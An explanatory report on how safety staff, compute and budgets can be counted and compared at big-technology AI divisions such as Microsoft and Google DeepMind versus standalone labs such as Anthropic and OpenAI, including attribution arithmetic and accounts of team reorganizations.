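# Safety Staff and Resources at Big-Technology AI Divisions and Standalone AI Labs

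## What counts as safety staff, and why shared staff are hard to count

Companies that build advanced AI models employ people to keep those models from causing serious harm. Journalists, researchers and the companies themselves often treat the number of these staff as a sign of how seriously a company takes the risk. But employees who also have other duties do much of this work, which makes the numbers hard to compare across companies.

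**Frontier models** are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. Two kinds of company build them. A **big-technology AI division** is a unit inside a large company with other major businesses. Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models inside Google, is the clearest case, and Microsoft and Amazon also develop models alongside much older and larger businesses. A **standalone lab** is a company whose main business is AI models, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes Claude. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its application to sell shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI.

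Google had security engineers, abuse reviewers and compliance lawyers long before it had Gemini, while Anthropic had to hire its own. A comparison depends on how much of these Google employees' time goes into **frontier safety work**, meaning work to prevent severe harm from the misuse, theft or loss of control of frontier models.

### Who does the work

**Alignment research** staff test whether a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, and look for training methods that make this less likely. **Dangerous-capability evaluation** staff write and run tests of whether a model could materially help someone cause severe harm, such as by building a biological weapon, or could cause such harm by itself. A large corporation usually has neither kind of staff before it builds a frontier model. It may have product testers and a red team that attacks its own networks, but they look for different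 problems.

**Safeguards** staff build the filters and monitors that stop misuse of a deployed model, and they investigate what the monitors flag. A corporation often already has something similar, such as spam filters, but not filters for conversations with a model. For example, Anthropic reviewed outside contractors' conversations after discovering that it had left its biological-weapons filters off for them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A Claude model searched every human message from the affected period and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, most of them from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

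**Trust and safety** staff write the rules for users of an online service, review reports of abuse and suspend accounts. Any corporation with a large consumer service has had such a department for years. Their work is hard to separate from safeguards work. The safeguards chapter in one of the test reports that Anthropic publishes with its models covers child safety, suicide and self-harm as well as requests for forbidden help. Much of this is outside frontier safety work, so a team with "safeguards" in its name counts only in part.

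**Security** staff watch networks for intruders, fix vulnerable software and control who can reach which systems. At a model developer they also guard the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. **Compliance** staff turn laws and company rules into checks, and keep the records that auditors ask for. **Policy** staff follow legislation and argue the company's position to governments. At an AI developer they may also help write the safety framework, the published policy that links a model's capabilities to required tests and protections. A large corporation normally has security, compliance and policy departments, some of them very large, before it trains any frontier model.

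Some teams don't fit anywhere on this list. For example, Anthropic's Societal Impacts team is made up of technical researchers who study how people use AI and work closely with the Policy and Safeguards teams. A reader could reasonably count them as safety staff or leave them out.

### Heads, hours, money and chips

The simplest measure is the number of people in safety jobs. It leaves out how much of their time goes to safety, how experienced they are, and the work that contractors and software do in place of staff. It also depends on which jobs are counted as safety jobs. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), a newspaper column, gave what it called a rough estimate that the people focused on making AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight. Including the security departments of Google, Microsoft and Amazon would make the total many times larger.

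Software makes safety headcounts harder to interpret every year. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on figures that Anthropic released that September, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of Anthropic's AI agents each week for a closer look, and only the 50 or so with the highest priority go to human reviewers. A headcount would include the reviewers and the engineers behind the monitors, but it would not measure the volume they cover.

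Full-time equivalents correct for divided time by counting two half-time people as one, but calculating them requires knowing how much of each person's time goes to safety. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, put technical safety research at 30 full-time equivalents at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 40 at Anthropic. Its author used an AI search tool to find organizations and estimated their numbers from their websites. For non-technical organizations, the author guessed what fraction of the staff worked on AI safety. The non-technical list has ten people each for OpenAI and DeepMind and no entry for Anthropic, although Anthropic has a policy team. These are an outsider's reasonable guesses, now more than a year old, and should not carry much weight in a ranking.

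A safety budget can include contractors, purchased software, outside testers and computing power, which headcount leaves out. But the figure is only as clear as the definition of safety spending behind it, and a shared department's budget has to be divided between safety and other work, just as its staff do. High salaries can also make a small team look like a large effort. Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Whether a company meets that target depends heavily on what it counts as "ethical use".

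Computing power is the fourth resource. Alignment researchers need chips to train and test models, and monitors need chips to run. Chips that serve customers or train the next model are not available for either. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes the allocation of computing power as one of three things that the public should be able to track. The company has released a first number, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives the details: safety work took about 6 percent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development between July 13 and July 20, 2026. (A second figure, about 12 percent, has reached the press in two incompatible versions. IT之家 presents it as safety's share of the research that AI itself carries out, EconoTimes as that AI-run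 research's share of the whole.)

The 6 percent figure probably understates Anthropic's safety effort. It excludes research that improves both capability and safety, as well as the separate computing power that runs Anthropic's safety classifiers. IT之家 reports that Anthropic also said safety research usually needs far less computing power than training a frontier model. A lab could therefore assign a fifth of its researchers to safety and still devote only a single-digit share of its chips to that work.

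Shared chips raise the same problem as shared staff. Anthropic runs its computing power as one pool and plans it as a total rather than by workload, so the 6 percent is based, as Gan observes, on best-effort labels for a single week. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose regular disclosures under fixed headings, but they concede that capability research is hard to define precisely. In their invented example, a company uses 4 percent of its computing power for research with little or no benefit to capability and another 4 percent for classifiers that check for misuse, so its safety share is either 4 or 8 percent, depending on whether the classifiers count.

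In an economic model, Gan assumes that a lab gives 50 percent of its computing power to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. That 5 percent is not directly comparable to Anthropic's 6 percent, which is a share of research computing power only. Measured the same way, safety's share in Gan's hypothetical lab is 5 parts out of 55, or about 9 percent.

Pledges can be ambiguous in the same way. In 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date" to research on aligning superintelligent AI over four years. Because that base was fixed, the pledged amount became a smaller share of OpenAI's total computing power as the company added data centers.

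None of the four measures captures results. Gan assumes that half of what a lab learns about safety needs no dedicated computing power. Under that assumption, doubling safety's share of computing power from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth. The true figure could be quite different, but results probably don't grow in proportion to either staff or computing power.

### Dividing up a shared department

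Attribution means estimating how much of the work of shared staff belongs to frontier model safety. The arithmetic is short:

$$\text{attributed staff} = N \times a \times f$$

Here $N$ is the number of people in the department, $a$ is the share of their time spent on AI safety of any kind, and $f$ is the share of that AI safety time spent on frontier models. The result is in full-time equivalents. Someone who spends a tenth of the week on AI safety, all of it on a frontier model, has $a = 0.1$ and $f = 1$.

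Suppose a corporation has a security department of 1,000 people, most of whom protect office laptops, payment systems and customer data. Under a low estimate, 5 percent of the department's time goes to AI safety. A fifth of that time concerns frontier models, and the rest goes to ordinary AI products such as a shopping assistant. Under a high estimate, the department counts defending its AI data centers as AI safety, so AI safety takes up 40 percent of its time, half of which concerns frontier models.

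| Time on AI safety | One fifth of it on frontier models | Half of it on frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 10 | 25 |
| 40 percent | 80 | 200 |

The same 1,000 people could count as 10 full-time equivalents or as 200. Both figures are reasonable, and an outsider has no way to choose between them. The range is so wide because the estimate multiplies two uncertain shares. The high and low values differ by a factor of eight for the first share and two and a half for the second, so the totals differ by a factor of twenty.

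For comparison, an invented standalone lab has 80 security staff who spend 70 percent of their time on AI safety and 90 percent of that on frontier models, equivalent to about 50 full-time staff. Depending only on the guess used for the corporation, the lab has either five times as many frontier security staff as the corporation or a quarter as many.

Simple counts are even less accurate. The corporation has 1,000 safety staff if the whole department is counted and none if only teams with "AI safety" in their name are counted, and both figures fall outside the range of 10 to 200. A company can publish an overcount without saying anything false, because a label such as "responsible AI", which Microsoft uses for its headcount, covers more than frontier safety.

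One reader of *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, who works at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, pointed out that the post counted 25 full-time equivalents at the centre, although perhaps a quarter of its work bears on governing the most advanced AI. Another reader, an academic, argued that the post misses more people than it wrongly includes, because many people do safety work in places that do not call themselves AI safety organizations. The academic may well be right about the field as a whole. At a corporation with thousands of security staff, however, overcounting is the bigger danger because so many people could be wrongly counted as AI safety staff.

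The formula can undercount some kinds of protection because it divides staff by hours. Suppose 20 guards protect a data center in which a tenth of the machines hold frontier models. The formula would count two guards toward frontier safety, but a standalone lab could not protect its own building equally well by hiring two guards. Incident responders are also hard to count by hours, since they may spend almost no time on the frontier model for a year and then, after a break-in, work on nothing else for a month. For such staff, a better measure is how many people the lab would have to hire, or pay a partner to supply, to be equally well protected. That number can be much higher than the formula's result.

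Better data would narrow the range with little effort. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish descriptions of about 30 research projects, chosen at random and weighted by the computing power they use, so that outsiders can check the labels. A corporation could do the same with a random sample of 30 people from its security department, which would be enough to tell whether the department spends 5 percent or 40 percent of its time on safety work.

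Instead of counting staff, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* measures safety's share of the publications of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. This works for alignment research, which researchers mostly want to publish, but fails for security and safeguards, where a company may want to disclose less about its work as that work improves.

### Share of what?

Suppose everyone agreed that the invented corporation has 150 frontier safety staff and the invented lab has 100. The corporation has more, but people usually want a percentage to judge priorities, and that requires a denominator. Say the corporation employs 200,000 people, including 5,000 in its AI division, 3,000 of whom have technical jobs. The lab employs 4,000 people, 1,500 of them in technical jobs.

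| Safety staff as a share of | Corporation | Standalone lab |
|---|---|---|
| Whole company | 0.075 percent | 2.5 percent |
| AI division (for the lab, the whole company) | 3 percent | 2.5 percent |
| Technical staff in AI | 5 percent | 6.7 percent |

The company with the higher share of safety staff changes each time the denominator changes. The whole-company figure is nearly meaningless for the corporation, because its warehouse workers and advertising salespeople have no bearing on how carefully it builds models. The division figure favors the corporation, because its AI division uses the parent company's recruiters, accountants and salespeople, while the lab employs its own. Dividing by technical staff removes most of that distortion and is the best of the three for comparing priorities, although each company decides for itself which jobs are technical.

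The numerator and denominator of a safety staffing percentage should count shared staff the same way. If a corporation includes 200 security staff attributed to its AI division in the safety total, it should also include shared employees who serve the division in other ways in the overall headcount, but companies have little reason to report them. Reorganizations can also change the percentage. When a company moves a safety team into or out of its AI division, as Google has done in both directions with DeepMind, the division's percentage changes even though the same people are doing the same work.

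## Microsoft: what its responsible AI headcount includes

Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, wrote in *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (May 2023) that nearly 350 people at the company worked on responsible AI. Of these, 129 did so full time, and for the rest it was "a core part of their jobs". Responsible AI is Microsoft's label for work on six principles: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. The 350 worked in policy, engineering, research and sales, so the count included many people who never test a model for dangerous capabilities.

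In its first annual transparency report, published in May 2024, Microsoft wrote that its "responsible AI community" had grown 16.6 percent in the second half of 2023, from 350 members to over 400. That percentage implies a total of about 408. More than half of the members now worked on responsible AI full time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024).

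Bloomberg Law reports that the added members were a mix of new hires and existing employees, but the proportions are unknown. The difference matters because existing employees added to the count may have dropped other work, or may only have received a new title for work they already did.

Part of the growth in Microsoft's full-time responsible AI staff was probably reassignment. If more than half of the 408 people worked full time, Microsoft had at least 205 full-timers, 76 more than the 129 of May 2023. But the whole group grew by only 58. Even if all 58 additional people were full time, at least 18 part-time members must have either gone full time or left and been replaced by full-time staff. Reassignment would fit Crampton's promise in 2023 to assign more people to responsible AI full time.

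### Full-time equivalents

"A core part of their jobs" could mean half the week or one afternoon. If the 221 part-timers of 2023 gave between 10 and 50 percent of their time, the total was between 151 full-time equivalents (129 + 22) and about 240 (129 + 110.5). The same calculation for 2024 can start from 400 people and treat "more than half" as 200.

| | People | Full time | Part time | Total if part-timers give 10 percent | Total if they give 50 percent |
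|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 350 | 129 | 221 | 151 | 240 |
| 2024 | 400 | 200 | 200 | 220 | 300 |

Four hours a week is hardly a core part of anyone's job, so the true totals are probably not at the low end. The table also shows that total working time may have grown faster than headcount, which rose by about a sixth. Assuming part-timers spent the same share of their time on responsible AI in both years, total working time rose by 46 percent if that share was a tenth and by 25 percent if it was half.

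Two days after the 2024 report came out, the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, estimated what share of Microsoft's AI workforce the new headcount represented. *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024) divides an assumed 300 full-time equivalents by 7,133, the number of AI employees that the data firm glass.ai had attributed to Microsoft in March 2023. The result is 4.2 percent, which the group rounded to "at most" 4 percent because the AI workforce had presumably grown since then.

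The figure of 300 is high but possible. It is the top of the range in the table, which assumes that every part-timer gives half the week. But "more than half" could mean well over half. If 240 of the 400 worked full time, the other 160 would need to give only 37.5 percent of their time to reach 300.

The denominator, glass.ai's count of 7,133 AI employees, is less reliable than the numerator. It is about a year older, and dividing the 2023 estimates by it gives 2.1 to 3.4 percent. It also depends on an outside firm's judgment of who counts as an AI employee. If a stricter definition yielded 5,000, the same 300 people would be 6 percent, so the true share could exceed the "at most" figure. The 300 also may not all be among the 7,133, because the responsible AI count includes policy and sales staff whom glass.ai may have left out. The evidence supports an estimate of a few percent but is not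 precise enough to justify a second digit.

### What the 400 worked on

The Center for AI Policy also objected to the work itself. Microsoft's 2024 report credited the responsible AI team with speeding up discovery in the natural sciences, which the center called prosocial but not the same as making Microsoft's own AI safe. The report also listed a prototype Excel tool for checking AI-written code, a study of how business users use explanations of AI output, and research on when code suggestions help programmers most. The center thought this looked more like market research than safety research. It also searched the 40-page report and found no instance of "catastrophe", "weapon", "nuclear" or "danger".

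This criticism of the label is convincing. A tool for checking AI-written code fits under "reliability", one of Microsoft's six principles, but does nothing to stop someone from building a biological weapon. The estimate is weakly supported, because the group inferred from a handful of projects that "a large portion" of the team did quality control, and a list of projects is a poor guide to how several hundred people spend their time. The point about vocabulary is also dated, since in its 2026 report Microsoft discusses biological, chemical and cyber weapons and the loss of control over AI agents, though it doesn't say how many staff work on these risks.

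In the attribution formula, the 220 to 300 full-time equivalents in 2024 are $N \times a$, the time spent on AI safety in Microsoft's broad sense. The share of that time spent on frontier models, $f$, is unknown. Microsoft had 22 to 30 full-time equivalents in frontier safety if $f$ was a tenth, and 110 to 150 if it was half. Both shares are guesses, but the critics' examples make a tenth more plausible than half.

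### The case for spreading the work

Microsoft has so many part-timers by design. Crampton argued that no single team or discipline could make a company of Microsoft's size follow its AI principles, and that Microsoft had already learned this from privacy, security and accessibility. It therefore copied the way it runs those functions. A central Office of Responsible AI, set up in 2019, writes the rules and coordinates the program, while people inside each business group apply them.

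The structure has become more elaborate since then. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes a corporate vice president in each group who is accountable for following the rules, a division lead who runs the day-to-day process, and lead "champions" who keep product teams informed. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, the champions are subject experts who also review impact assessments, in which teams set out what their AI systems could do to people. A Responsible AI Council, led by the company's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, sits above them all and meets every quarter. A committee of the board of directors receives regular reports.

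This arrangement makes sense because someone who sits with a product team can object to a feature while it is still being designed, whereas a central reviewer may see it only in the week before launch. A few hundred people also could not follow every AI product at Microsoft in detail. But champions are less independent, since someone whose main job is to ship a product has a reason to find it acceptable. The part-time duty is also easy to postpone when deadlines are tight. How well the arrangement works depends on whether the central office can overrule a product team and how often it does.

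Mackie writes in *Microsoft Ramping Up Its 'Responsible AI Program'* that the Ethics and Society team had pioneered responsible AI at Microsoft, and credits the newsletter Platformer with breaking the story of its elimination in March 2023. According to Crampton, Microsoft had invested in the team behind its Azure OpenAI Service in 2022 and moved some Ethics and Society members into user research and design teams. It then wound down the rest of the team, which affected seven people.

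Seven people are about 2 percent of the 350, so the closure barely changes the headline count. The transfers might not change it at all, because a specialist who moves from a dedicated ethics team to a design team and keeps responsible AI as a core duty is still counted, even though they spend less time on it. Crampton presented the closure as a lesson in organizational structure, which is compatible with Bloomberg Law's account of it as one of the layoffs that hit trust and safety teams across the industry.

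### Reviews, red-team operations and training

Microsoft has since stopped counting staff and counts activity instead. The people and processes section of its 2025 report describes the roles in its responsible AI community but gives no total. The community includes the champions and their leaders, responsible AI engineers, Microsoft Research and the AI Red Team. Any count would depend heavily on how many of the researchers and champions are included.

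Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) gives no responsible AI headcount. The phrase "approximately 400 people" appears in it and matches the old headcount, but it refers to people who work at a data center in Quincy, Washington. The report gives many other figures for groups of people, such as the more than 80 employees who helped rewrite the company's internal AI rules and the more than 3,000 engineers who attended workshops on the risks of AI agents, but none of them is a count of safety staff.

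Microsoft's largest activity figure is nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026, or about ten per working day. Microsoft describes these as cases that employees "submitted to receive guidance from experts". An employee answers a short set of factual questions, and software sorts the case by risk and assigns the requirements. Some reviews may therefore involve little expert attention, which is sensible for low-risk features but makes the total a poor measure of effort. The 2,500 reviews would occupy about three people for a year if each took two hours of expert time, and more than 50 people if each took 40 hours.

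Sensitive-use reviews are more selective. A case qualifies if foreseeable use or misuse of the system could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Microsoft handled more than 450 cases in the same twelve months, almost a quarter of the roughly 1,900 since 2019. More than 30 percent concerned AI agents and similar autonomous features, and nearly 30 percent involved custom systems for particular customers, often in health care or finance. This work is valuable, but a system can be highly sensitive without involving a frontier model, as a hospital's scheduling system can be. The total also doesn't show how many products the reviewers blocked, delayed or changed, which would be more informative.

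The AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, one and a half times as many as the year before. An operation might last days or months, and might target a new model or an email assistant. This is probably the activity figure closest to frontier safety work, because the team concentrates on new, high-impact technology. Microsoft also used outside testers, who would not appear in any staff count. It worked with ten firms on general red teaming, and with eight firms and government institutes that specialize in severe risks such as biological and chemical weapons.

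The training figure is the least informative. According to the 2026 report, 99 percent of employees have completed the latest edition of Trust Code, Microsoft's business conduct course, in which responsible AI is one of the more prominent topics. Completion was also 99 percent in January 2025. The rate will always be about that high for a compulsory company-wide course, and completing it doesn't make employees part of the safety staff.

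Figures from the Microsoft Security Response Center, which handles outside reports of security flaws, are more informative because they include how many submissions led to full cases after review. The center received over 11,000 submissions in 2025, of which more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases.

### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft reports a far larger staff figure for security than for responsible AI. In November 2023, after Chinese hackers had broken into customers' email accounts earlier that year, it began the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide program to repair its own defenses. Microsoft said in a September 2024 progress report that the effort involved the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers.

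Adding the 34,000 to the 400 would produce a meaningless total. The 34,000 measures working time, while the 400 is a count of people, many of them part time. Some people could also be counted in both, because a security engineer may have responsible AI duties. Above all, very little of the initiative has to do with AI models. It covers the whole company, including employee accounts, corporate networks, the systems that build Windows, and the cloud services that customers rent.

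Some of the initiative's work does protect Microsoft's models, since the company trains and runs them on its own infrastructure. But outsiders can't estimate what share of it counts as frontier safety work, and a small error in that share would outweigh everything else in the count. A tenth of a percent of the initiative would be 34 full-time equivalents, but 1 percent would be 340, more than the table's highest estimate for all responsible AI work in 2024.

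### Who handles frontier risks, and for which models

Microsoft deals with the most severe risks under a separate policy. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) set risk thresholds for three capabilities: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; and advanced autonomy, meaning the ability to carry out expert-level tasks alone. The February update, *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), adds loss of control and harmful manipulation but sets no thresholds for them. Microsoft is still researching how to test for these two and how much risk to accept.

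Staff first screen a model with difficult general benchmarks in areas such as scientific reasoning and software engineering, on the theory that a model has to be good at these before it can be dangerous. They run these tests during and after the main phase of training, after later fine-tuning and before release, then at least every six months. If a model shows frontier capabilities, testers assess it more deeply and try to draw out the most it can do, for example by fine-tuning it or connecting it to tools. They then rate each risk as low, medium, high or critical. For weapons, "high" includes a model that meaningfully helps someone with a general science or engineering education develop a known threat.

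A model that scores high or critical needs safeguards that lower its score to medium or low before release. If Microsoft cannot lower the score enough, it commits to pausing development and deployment.

The "Executive Officers" responsible for AI governance "or their delegates" make the final decision on release. They receive the test results and a written case that the safeguards are adequate and that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Crampton, as chief responsible AI officer, reviews any change to the framework. Experts independent of the team that built the model decide whether to bring in outside evaluators. The policy does not name a dedicated frontier safety team or give a staff number. It also does not specify how senior a delegate must be.

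The update does make it clearer which models are in scope. Microsoft screens any model that falls under the frontier rules of laws such as the EU AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and New York's RAISE Act. It also screens any model, its own or another company's, that it has fine-tuned with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original amount is unknown for another company's model, the threshold is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Otherwise the framework governs only Microsoft's own models, and it doesn't cover Microsoft's part in approving OpenAI's releases. The wider responsible AI program does cover OpenAI's models. In 2024 its pre-deployment reviews and red teaming included every flagship model that Microsoft added to the Azure OpenAI Service.

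The framework doesn't name any Microsoft models. The obvious candidate is MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model that the company's Microsoft AI division built from scratch and released in public preview in August 2026. Microsoft AI (2026) describes it as competitive with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is well behind Anthropic's best current models, so it is debatable whether it is a frontier model. According to Microsoft's 2026 transparency report, its developers focused on the risks of harmful content, agents and misuse for cyberattacks. Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* contains no ratings on the framework's four-step scale and refers readers to the technical paper for safety evaluations.

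MAI-Thinking-1 also shows why even Microsoft might struggle to produce a frontier safety headcount. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* explains that the division trained the model for safety with the same reinforcement learning system it used for capability. A single scoring scheme penalized both dangerous answers and needless refusals. An engineer who adjusts that scheme is making the model safer and more useful at the same time, so the hours can't be divided between the two. Anthropic avoided this problem in its 6 percent computing figure by excluding research that serves both purposes, but a company that trains for safety the way Microsoft does would be excluding some of its most important safety work.

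## Google: safety teams moved into and out of DeepMind

Google has mostly given responsible AI work to dedicated teams, whereas Microsoft spreads it across its product groups. Since 2021, Google has moved these teams among its research division, Google DeepMind and the corporate department that also handles lobbying.

### Responsible AI outside the merged lab

In February 2021 Google put its responsible AI teams under a single executive, Marian Croak. *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021) described the change as an attempt to stabilize groups that worked on ethics research and products. The change followed a public dispute over the departure of Timnit Gebru, who had co-led Google's research on AI ethics. The teams belonged to Google Research and had little power over product teams. As one employee explained in Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double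 AI ethics team* (2022), the researchers had to persuade product teams that ethics would make a product better, and if they failed, the product team went ahead without them.

In April 2023 Google merged its two main AI research groups, the Brain team from Google Research and DeepMind, a London company it had bought in 2014. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's cofounder, became chief executive of the new unit, Google DeepMind, which was to build Google's most capable models. Hassabis and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told employees in *Google DeepMind* that combining the groups would speed up progress and help Google build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly". In a separate message on the website of Google DeepMind (2023), Hassabis also stressed closer collaboration and simpler decisions.

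The merger left the responsible AI teams in Google Research, under James Manyika. Pichai listed responsible AI among the fields that would stay there, along with health, climate and quantum computing. DeepMind had its own alignment researchers, but for the next year Google's responsible AI researchers worked in a different division from the people training Gemini.

### The moves of early 2024

In January 2024 Google broke up Responsible Innovation, a small team that checked internal projects against the AI Principles, the company's published rules for developing and using AI. The team lost its founder and leader, Jen Gennai, and 90 percent of its members went to Trust and Safety, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. The move kept them within global affairs, the division that also handles lobbying and public policy. Trust and Safety was part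 of that division, and so was the compliance office where OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* places the old team.

Google spokesperson Brian Gabriel said the change put the team at the center of trust and safety work that already fed into product reviews. Nobody lost their job. But employees said they did not know how Google would carry out future AI Principles reviews, according to HyScaler's *Discover Google AI Ethics Team Crumbles As Leader Departs And Faces Restructuring*.

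A month later DeepMind formed its AI Safety and Alignment organization. WinBuzzer's *Google DeepMind Unveils New AI Safety and Alignment Organization* (2024) presents it as a counterpart to OpenAI's Superalignment team and as a sign that Google meant to develop AI responsibly despite competitive pressure. Anca Dragan, a computer science professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who had worked on safety at Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, led the organization. She kept her laboratory at Berkeley, so even the organization's head would be hard to count in full-time equivalents.

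In April 2024 Pichai moved the Responsible AI teams from Google Research into DeepMind. He wrote in the memo *Building for our AI future* that this was "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Other responsibility teams, probably including Responsible Innovation, had recently moved to the central Trust and Safety department, where Google was investing more in testing AI. Pichai expected the changes to clarify who was accountable and strengthen the feedback between models, products and users, according to Silicon UK's *Google Consolidates DeepMind And AI Research Teams* (2024). In the same memo, he also moved the remaining model-building teams from Google Research into DeepMind.

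Within a few months, Google had put its responsibility researchers with the model developers and placed its reviewers in a corporate department. This arrangement makes sense if researchers mainly need access to models and reviewers mainly need authority over products. It works less well for people who test models for dangerous capabilities, because they need both.

In October 2024, Google moved the team behind the Gemini app, its rival to ChatGPT, into DeepMind from another part of the company. Pichai wrote in Google's *The AI opportunity* that this would improve feedback and get new models into the app faster. The move put DeepMind's safety researchers in the same division as the people responsible for a consumer product and its launch dates.

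### How many people

In 2024, one of DeepMind's safety leads answered a question about the size of its AGI alignment and frontier safety teams. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) The lead wrote that any number from 30 to 50 people was defensible, depending on where one drew the boundaries. That range excluded people working on present-day safety and on making models resistant to attack.

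The teams grew by 39 percent in 2023 and by another 37 percent in the first part of 2024. The lead calculated these rates using one arbitrary boundary, but expected others to give similar results. Together, the rates mean that the teams nearly doubled in under two years ($1.39 \times 1.37 \approx 1.90$), from between 16 and 26 people at the start of 2023. The percentages look impressive partly because the teams were small. They added about 14 people at the low end of the range and about 24 at the high end.

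The 2025 analysis of the AI safety field gives a later figure of 30 full-time equivalents, which matches the low end of the lead's own range but is weaker evidence than that range. If the teams had kept growing by 37 percent a year, they would have had roughly 55 to 95 people by the middle of 2026, but this estimate extrapolates from a short period of fast growth and shouldn't replace the older figure in a comparison.

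Google's company-wide statements are less useful. In 2021 it promised to double its AI ethics team, but a year later gave Tech Brew few details about its progress. In a 2024 memo, Pichai promised more investment in testing but gave no figure. In August 2026 the company said that "many teams across Google work on AI safety and responsibility", which can't be compared with Microsoft's 400 or any other figure.

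In March 2024 Google cut fewer than 10 jobs from a trust and safety solutions group of about 250, according to people inside the company cited in The Star's *Google trims jobs in trust and safety* (2024). The group is part of a larger department, and nothing suggests that most of its members worked on AI. During the cuts, Google asked members of the group to stay on standby over a weekend to deal with problematic outputs from Gemini.

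That weekend is an example of standby capacity, which a count of hours does not capture. If all 250 people had worked both days, they would have put in 500 working days, or a little over two full-time jobs for a year. But a standalone lab that hired two people could not have put 250 on the problem by Saturday morning. It is less clear how much this reserve contributes to frontier safety, since fixing embarrassing or offensive answers is mostly ordinary product work.

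### New leadership in August 2026

On August 5, 2026, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would stop running DeepMind day to day and become chair of DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. In the letter, which Gruber (2026) quotes at length, Hassabis wrote that he felt AGI was close at hand and wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture". Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over as senior vice president. According to Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, Kavukcuoglu reports to Pichai, oversees Gemini's development and has no separate chief executive title.

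The official reason for the change leaves out the commercial background. Gemini 3.5 Pro, the next flagship model, had missed three release deadlines in recent months, and several leading researchers had left for OpenAI and Anthropic. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, announced on the same day that he was leaving to start a company. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, Nolan (2026) reports that three DeepMind engineers saw the change as a loss of independence for the lab and a shift of power from London to Google's headquarters in California. One called it a "small step" in a longer trend. Google disputed that power was moving to California and said that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

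The practical change for safety staff is that Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, now runs the lab and is directly responsible for releasing Gemini. Hassabis had also been responsible for Gemini, but he had led DeepMind since before Google bought it, and employees associated him with its separate identity. It is unclear how much say he still has over releases as chair.

### The transfer of the AI responsibility team

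Later that month Google prepared to move an AI responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into global affairs. Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal reviewed the internal email announcing the plan, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that the transfer was due in early September as part of a wider reorganization.

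The team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which is frontier safety work. It also studies the psychological effects of chatbots on users, work that falls outside frontier safety as defined here. How the team divides its time between the two is unknown. If a third to two thirds of its time goes to weapons risks, the 90 people amount to 30 to 60 full-time equivalents of frontier safety work.

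Staff told managers that the move would make their research less independent and limit their view of what the Gemini developers were doing. Without that view, they might not know which research questions to ask, according to *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, Blueprint for Free Speech's fuller summary of the Journal's report. They also worried about missing threats in new models, including cybersecurity threats. Some asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, but Google turned them down.

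Google denied that the move would affect its safety programs. It said that bringing the responsibility teams closer together would strengthen "their ability to inform safety for our models and products". The 2024 reorganization gives this claim some support. Google moved other responsibility teams into Trust and Safety that year, when it was already part of global affairs, and expanded its AI testing. The 90 people would therefore be joining colleagues who do related work. Some of the 90 may have moved from Google Research to DeepMind before the move to global affairs.

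Daily News' *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns* reports that the safety teams working on model behavior, privacy and security were to stay in DeepMind, and that the transferred team was to keep its access to DeepMind's computing power. These details need more caution than the rest because they come from an unsigned summary. If they are right, the team could still run its tests. The fears were more about access to people and plans than to computing power. All these accounts were written before the move took effect, so they are evidence of what staff expected, not of what happened to their work.

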